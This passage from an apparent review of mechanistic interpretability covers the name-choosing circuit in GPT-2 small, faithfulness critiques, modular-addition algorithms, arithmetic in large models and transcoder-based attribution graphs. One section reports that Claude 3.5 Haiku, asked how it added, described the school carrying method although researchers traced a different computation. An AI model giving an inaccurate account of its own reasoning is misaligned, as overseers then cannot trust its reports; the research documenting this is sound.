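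**S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence. At "to" they read from the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51, and what they write changes the queries of the name movers so that these attend less to "John". This message could contain the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Putting random names in the same places keeps the position and loses the name. Swapping the first two names reverses the position and keeps the name. The results fit a simple sum:

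$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original message and −1 for one that points to the other name, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 when the name is random. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so "John" then had almost as large a lead as "Mary" had originally. Position has more than twice as much effect as the name, so the heads mostly pass on where the unwanted name is, not which name it is. They seem to pass on a relative position, since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

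At "to", **name movers** attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and supply the answer by raising the logit of the name they attend to. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed many names straight through each head's value and output matrices. The name's own token was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

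**Negative name movers** also read from "Mary", but they lower its logit. **Backup name movers** contribute little in the intact model, and the researchers found them only when they removed the name movers.

The explanation leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed intact in all these experiments. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers were removed.

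### What the circuit recovers

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template. They did the same to the circuit's heads at positions where they have no role in the explanation. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Because the averages come from sentences with the same grammar, they still contain the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains which name the model chooses, but not why it produces a name.

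A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads, and with fewer induction and duplicate-token heads, scored about as well, so the 87% is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete. For a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or one whole group. But a search for the sets that widened the gap most found some with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. The model evidently also chooses the name in ways that the circuit does not include.

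### Heads that take over

The most surprising result was that removing all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The researchers chose the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and one prefers "John". The researchers guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so may teach it to cope with missing parts.

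Removing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change what two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, compute. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as these two and run in parallel with them, and 10.0 is in a later layer. The removal can change the two heads' effect on the logits only through the final normalisation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other heads do not switch on when needed either. Instead of removing 9.6 and 9.9, they moved the two heads' outputs in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for the same sentence with the names exchanged ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. A true backup would do nothing until the signal from the name movers had mostly gone. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line instead:

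$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

The slope $\gamma$ is negative, so these heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and weakening the name movers weakens this opposition in proportion. An ablation compares only two points on the line, which makes a gradual change look like compensation triggered by the ablation. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved, but it became a straight line when the researchers also controlled 10.7.

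This is better evidence than a single ablation because the fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps that the researchers had left out of the fit, though other smooth curves might have predicted them too. The experiment left the output of the third name mover, head 10.0, free to change, so the disturbance was smaller than the one that first revealed the backup heads.

### A head that stops the model from repeating itself

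Wang and colleagues could only speculate that head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name to help the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that in ordinary text the head generally lowers the model's prediction of a token that has already appeared. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

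The weights support this account. The researchers calculated how the head changes the model's predictions after reading each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to that same token.

They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. It could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and it could write only by lowering the logit of the token it read. They scored the result on a large sample of web text:

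$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. The share came to 76.9%. This is a stronger kind of result than the 87% for the whole circuit because it covers ordinary text, not just one type of sentence. However, the researchers kept the head's real attention weights for the tokens it could still read. So the test confirms what the head does with a predicted token but, as they acknowledge, does not predict how strongly the head will act.

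Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" by the same mechanism, because the name movers predict that name and it is already in the sentence. When the name movers are removed, the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads account for 39% of the resulting compensation.

### A score that depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on many small decisions about how to remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these decisions one at a time. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated outside heads at all positions but left the circuit's heads intact everywhere. It rose substantially when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the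 heads. Ablating connections at specific positions, which matches the original hypothesis best, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the ratios for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The second calculation also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

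The average in this example also hides poor matches. On individual sentences, Miller and colleagues found scores ranging from below zero to far above 100%. They conclude that the best circuit for a task depends on the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. Setting the heads outside the circuit to zero, for example, also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the heads that provide it.

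### The model's own mistakes

If the circuit describes how the model chooses a name, it should also choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), using the 884 sentences out of 100,000 that GPT-2 small got wrong. The table shows how often the circuit chose the same name as the model. Faithfulness here is measured with the fully ablated model as zero, so it is not directly comparable with the 87%.

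| Replacement for the rest of the heads | Faithfulness | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name sentences | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activation from one three-name sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | 0.906 | Almost 100% | 10.0% |

When averages replace the activity of the rest of the model, the circuit gives the right name for about 85% of the sentences the model gets wrong. The circuit performs the task better than the model, but this makes it a worse explanation of the model because it doesn't reproduce most of the model's errors. Any overall score hides this problem because the model rarely makes errors.

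Zhang and colleagues recovered missing influences by adding 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit. The expanded circuit reproduced the model's wrong answer on 75.1% of 225 errors from new sentences, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

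One of the restored influences is the object being given away. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been a snack. This change alone corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The effect ran largely through the S-inhibition heads. The three-step procedure does not include the object's influence, since whether John gives away a bone or a snack should not affect which name appears twice.

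### Sentences with two repeated names

The procedure should also fail when a sentence repeats both names, because crossing out every repeated name leaves nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With an extra "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. The second "Mary" led to more errors, as the explanation predicted, but the model still chose "Mary" in most cases, which the explanation did not predict.

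In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on sentences like these. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Sentence | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

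The original circuit's performance barely dropped, even though the procedure it was thought to use should have failed completely. This happened because the ablation keeps the input that the circuit's duplicate-token heads get from the second "John", but replaces what they would receive from any other position, including the second "Mary", with averages. That leaves "John" as the only repeated name the circuit can detect, so the experimenters had unintentionally marked it as the name to avoid.

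Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 for each repetition, which brought the circuit down to somewhat less than 80% of the model's logit difference on both variants. When they searched for the circuit again with path patching, they found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The list of heads therefore holds for these variants, but the three-step procedure does not. In the model, the S-inhibition heads receive signals about both repeated names and must favour one. Which name they favour seems to depend partly on word order. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and the previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first. How the model selects which name to suppress is still unclear.

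### The same task in other models

Models can do this task equally well in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six were right on 98.9% to 99.8% of the sentences. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when replaced with those from another sentence, usually switch the output to that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five needed only two. With a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others three. The list of 26 heads therefore describes one trained model, and a different seed might have led to another list.

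### One head, different signals

Everything so far describes an average over many sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each sentence from a single run of the model, without patching. Their method explains why a head reads from one position rather than another. A standard decomposition splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that, leaving out the scaling, the score for reading from position $j$ at position $i$ becomes

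$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Both $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers, so the score splits further into one piece for each pairing of an earlier head or MLP layer with a direction. The method removes the most important pieces one at a time until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method then repeats the analysis for the heads that produced these signals.

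In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the indirect object or the subject comes first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template. The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many heads and signals, but name mover head 9.9 receives very different signals in each.

When the subject comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. The S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This cannot work when the indirect object comes first, because the model processes that name without access to the later words that would show it is part of a pair. Head 9.9 then relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

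The mark on "Kelly" reaches head 9.9 through the head's key, although the original study by Wang and colleagues assumed that the name movers' keys contained little of use for the task and examined only their queries. Zhang and colleagues also found that the keys matter, since changing the name movers' keys at the right name was enough to reproduce 35 of the model's errors.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves. A language model wrote each description from texts in which the signal was strong, and a separate test checked whether the description fitted such texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, but passing is weak evidence for a label as specific as "second item in a parallel pair". The method also stops tracing at MLP layers, so it cannot show what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

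Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced how mGPT, a multilingual model, solves it in these languages and in English. The model used many of the same heads in all four. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, whatever the language, so some of the signals must also be common to all four. Within each group, the circuits separated by language because the shared heads also received signals specific to one language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how much their syntax differs (0.83) and how distantly they are related (0.88). However, four languages give only six pairs, and three of them are Romance languages, so the gap between English and the rest could account for much of the correlation.

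## Addition: a small transformer explained almost fully, and large models explained in part

The circuit that chooses names in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, and the explanation of it leaves out the MLP layers. Arithmetic depends far more on neurons. The most complete account of it comes from a network that can only do modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model takes the tokens $a$, $b$ and "=" as input and outputs one logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

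The researchers trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these, but took around 10,000 passes through the training data to get the rest right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nothing in the tokens shows that 5 comes after 4, so the model had to learn the order of the numbers from the sums alone.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this at several frequencies $k$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$:

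1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these numbers and combine the products into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ for the two angles, the identities are

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

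3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these values over the frequencies, $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

Step 3 needs no further multiplication of activations, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each $c$ and can be stored in the weights. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the logit is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of 113, which means the model needs no separate division step.

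Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43), with the cosine first. Step 2 gives

$$(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22, \qquad (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

which is the point for 2. The table shows what steps 3 and 4 then give for each answer, with both weights $\alpha_k$ set to 1.

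| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 above the closest wrong answer. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score lower at the other. Modulo 113, the points on the circle are so close together that a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015 before scaling. The trained model uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

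### How well the weights and neurons fit

If this is what the model does, the weights from the neurons to the logits should consist of just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in $c$ for each of the five frequencies. These patterns make up almost all of the weight matrix, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern has a corresponding direction in the space of neuron activations, and the activations along that direction should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. These functions account for 93% to 98% of the variance along these directions.

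Single neurons fit somewhat less well. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation by a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and products of two such waves, all at one frequency. This accounted for over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons divide into groups by frequency, and each group influences the logits only through waves of its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 have a negligible effect on the logits at other frequencies.

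Replacing the 433 activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was mostly noise. Removing only the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

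The account also helps explain grokking. The researchers measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies, and again without them. After about 1,400 passes, the first loss began to fall and the second began to rise, but the model's ordinary loss on unseen sums did not drop sharply until about 9,400. As with induction heads, the sudden improvement followed a gradual change inside the model, which was already building the circuit while it still answered from memory. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, because the circuit achieves the same result with smaller weights.

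### The Clock and the Pizza

The second step of the algorithm, the multiplication, remained the least explained. An attention head can multiply because its attention weight depends on the input and scales the vector that the head reads. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what happens when attention cannot do this. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with every attention weight fixed. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles. The networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while those with fixed attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

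A head with fixed weights can only average the two points:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line reveals the sum. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, which makes the two ends of each line point the same way. The resulting logit is

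$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Using the midpoint of the two points introduces an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, but the factor is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08. If the two points are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the sum.

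The networks with fixed attention showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in such a network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs. The ordinary network was 100% accurate with three circles.

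Between these extremes, the researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. More ordinary attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before the Clock became dominant. Some networks seem to combine both algorithms. Many were harder to classify because they placed numbers on other shapes, such as a line or a three-dimensional curve, instead of clean circles. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer passed the test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test is strict, so some that failed may still be close to circular, but Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of the networks that failed for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies in one-layer MLPs was about half the modulus,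 far more than in transformers.

### Neurons as slices of an integral

Zhong and colleagues had found that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. They had not explained how ReLU neurons manage it in trained networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the answer in a regularity of the weights. Each neuron $i$ responds to a wave with some shift $\phi_i$, and its output weights form a wave in $c$ with almost exactly twice that shift. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

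$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big[\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and only their sum doubles the angle. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Using the weights alone, they also proved an upper limit on this error, but it was much looser, at 48% to 70%.

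The analysis was repeated on 151 networks that differed in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore fits most but not all of the networks.

In the main network, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), although fixed attention rules the Clock out. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, the first factor is +0.90, so the term helps where the Pizza is weak. For 5 + 4, it is −0.62, so the term reduces the signal where the Pizza is strong. This evens out the logits, so they look like a Clock's. A formula can therefore fit a model's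 outputs well but describe the wrong mechanism, and here only the weights showed the difference.

A simple mechanism can also look complicated when it is analysed with the wrong mathematics. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use few if the numbers are first reordered. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$ and 5 is $3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication becomes the addition of angles again, and the neurons separate by frequency.

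### A bag of heuristics in Llama 3 8B

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, alongside everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It has a single token for every number up to 1,000, so it produces the whole answer at once.

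Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer correctly.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. The answer comes from several such rules combined. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers from 140 to 165, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three increases, which makes it about 7 times as probable as a number that gets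 two.

To find out how common such neurons are, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts on which each neuron contributes most to the right answer with the prompts that fit each rule. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. For each of the four operations, 91% of 3,200 important neurons followed at least one rule. However, a neuron can miss many of a rule's cases and still pass this test, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the activations.

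Ablations gave better evidence. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applies to, and had a smaller effect on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply.

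When the model got a problem wrong, the neurons that applied to it raised the right answer by slightly less in total than when it got a problem right, even though more neurons applied. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following one general algorithm.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. Instead of starting from the neurons, they looked at how the residual stream represents a number $a$. They found that they could approximate the vector as

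$$C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, and here four circles share one line. The periods suit decimal numbers. To add 36 and 59, a model can add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or half a turn, the position of 5. On the one with period 100, they are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and the total of 342 is the position of 95.

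The circle with period 100 gives a rough size, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away from 95 on that circle. The short periods separate these neighbours. If the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 each add a cosine to the logit, as in the small network, the correct last digit scores 3 and no other digit scores more than 0.5.

To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the stream for the right number, or an approximation of that stream. The real activations raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The helix, which uses nine numbers per input, raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

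In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers convert that helix into logits. 1% of the model's neurons were enough to get 80% of prompts right. The researchers fitted the input to each of these neurons' non-linear functions as a combination of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Using these formulas instead of the real inputs preserved about 75% of the performance the model had with the same neurons' real inputs.

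Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the helix. They could not isolate the multiplication that defines the Clock, and they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the MLP layers build the helix for the sum. A Pizza network also ends up with waves in $a+b$, so such waves are consistent with either method. In Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right, the helix for the sum mattered less than in the other models. The representation of single numbers may also contain more than a helix. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical compression.

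### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which links learned features, rather than neurons, by how much they contribute to one another. The model splits the sum between two parallel paths:

| Path | Information about the numbers | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
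| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The features in the middle column work like entries in a memorised addition table. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That explanation reproduces what people write about addition, but does not describe the computation the researchers had traced.

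The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. For example, it is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. This supports the label well, because the last digit changed to that of 9 plus 9 in a context unlike the original sum.

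### Rules or an algorithm

The accounts of the large models have much in common. Both studies of open models found heads that bring the numbers together and MLP layers that compute the result. The helix's periods of 10 and 100 correspond closely to Haiku's two paths. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, earlier work on a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL had already found a similar division, with slow waves for the size of the answer and fast ones for remainders.

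The heuristics and the waves may partly be the same thing. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but it also responds to one part of a wave with period 10. In the small networks, each neuron on its own would look like a crude rule about $a+b$, and it was only clear from the weights that the neurons together approximate an integral. The disagreement is over whether the neurons in a language model are related in a similar way. If they are, the shift of a neuron's input wave should predict its output weights, as in Yip and colleagues' networks, but if the rules are independent, it should not. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark report such a relation, so the evidence doesn't show that the whole mechanism is a Clock, though it may also be too early to call it a bag of unrelated rules.

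### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that at least part of the mechanism is general. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it does not add modulo 12 on that circle, as the small transformer does modulo 113.

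The researchers found this by patching small parts of the residual stream. At the last position, the month and the number of months to add were still represented separately just before the MLP layer of layer 18. Directly after it, the researchers could patch in a different answer. They then transferred activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Activations from the August question made it complete a plain sum with 14, not with 2, February's number. This second transfer worked in over 60% of cases, counting an odd side effect in which the model answered 114 instead of 14.

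Activations from questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", still produced the right sum in 63% of transfers. The model therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

Feucht and colleagues attribute the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The model uses these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The small transformer's neurons are also grouped by frequency. The researchers could steer answers about months with directions they found using only plain sums, which is good evidence that the waves matter. But they had to amplify the waves tenfold, so later layers probably use other information as well.

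These experiments on open models all used numbers short enough to be single tokens. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, read each digit separately and need extra steps to combine them. Long numbers also require carrying from one digit to the next. *Close enough?* describes work on ten-digit addition in which a model's errors tended to be off by one. This happened because noise pushed an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

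## Claude 3.5 Haiku: planning a rhyme and breaking a line

The account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses learned features instead of neurons. One such feature is for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Many researchers who study language models have switched from neurons to features since 2023 because they found that too many neurons were polysemantic. A list of such neurons cannot show a model's concepts one at a time, but a second model might be able to separate the concepts.

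### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The simplest such model is a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model, turns it into a much longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. There are far more directions than entries in $x$, so there are countless ways to write $x$ as a sum of them. The second term favours sums with few active features. If the superposition hypothesis is right, those features should correspond to the concepts present in the text.

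A sparse autoencoder describes a vector, but not the step that produced it. To trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, a researcher would still have to go through the layer's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the neurons.

*Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

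$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active at each token.

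Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers shortens the explanation, because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be wrong. In the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other, and if this also happens in the language model, the shorter one omits it.

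### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output on one prompt, and through which other features:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the active features, every head's attention pattern and the constants used in normalisation.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction of its output. The result is called the replacement model.
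3. Add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed vector at each layer and position. These vectors are the error nodes, and with them the output matches the original exactly.
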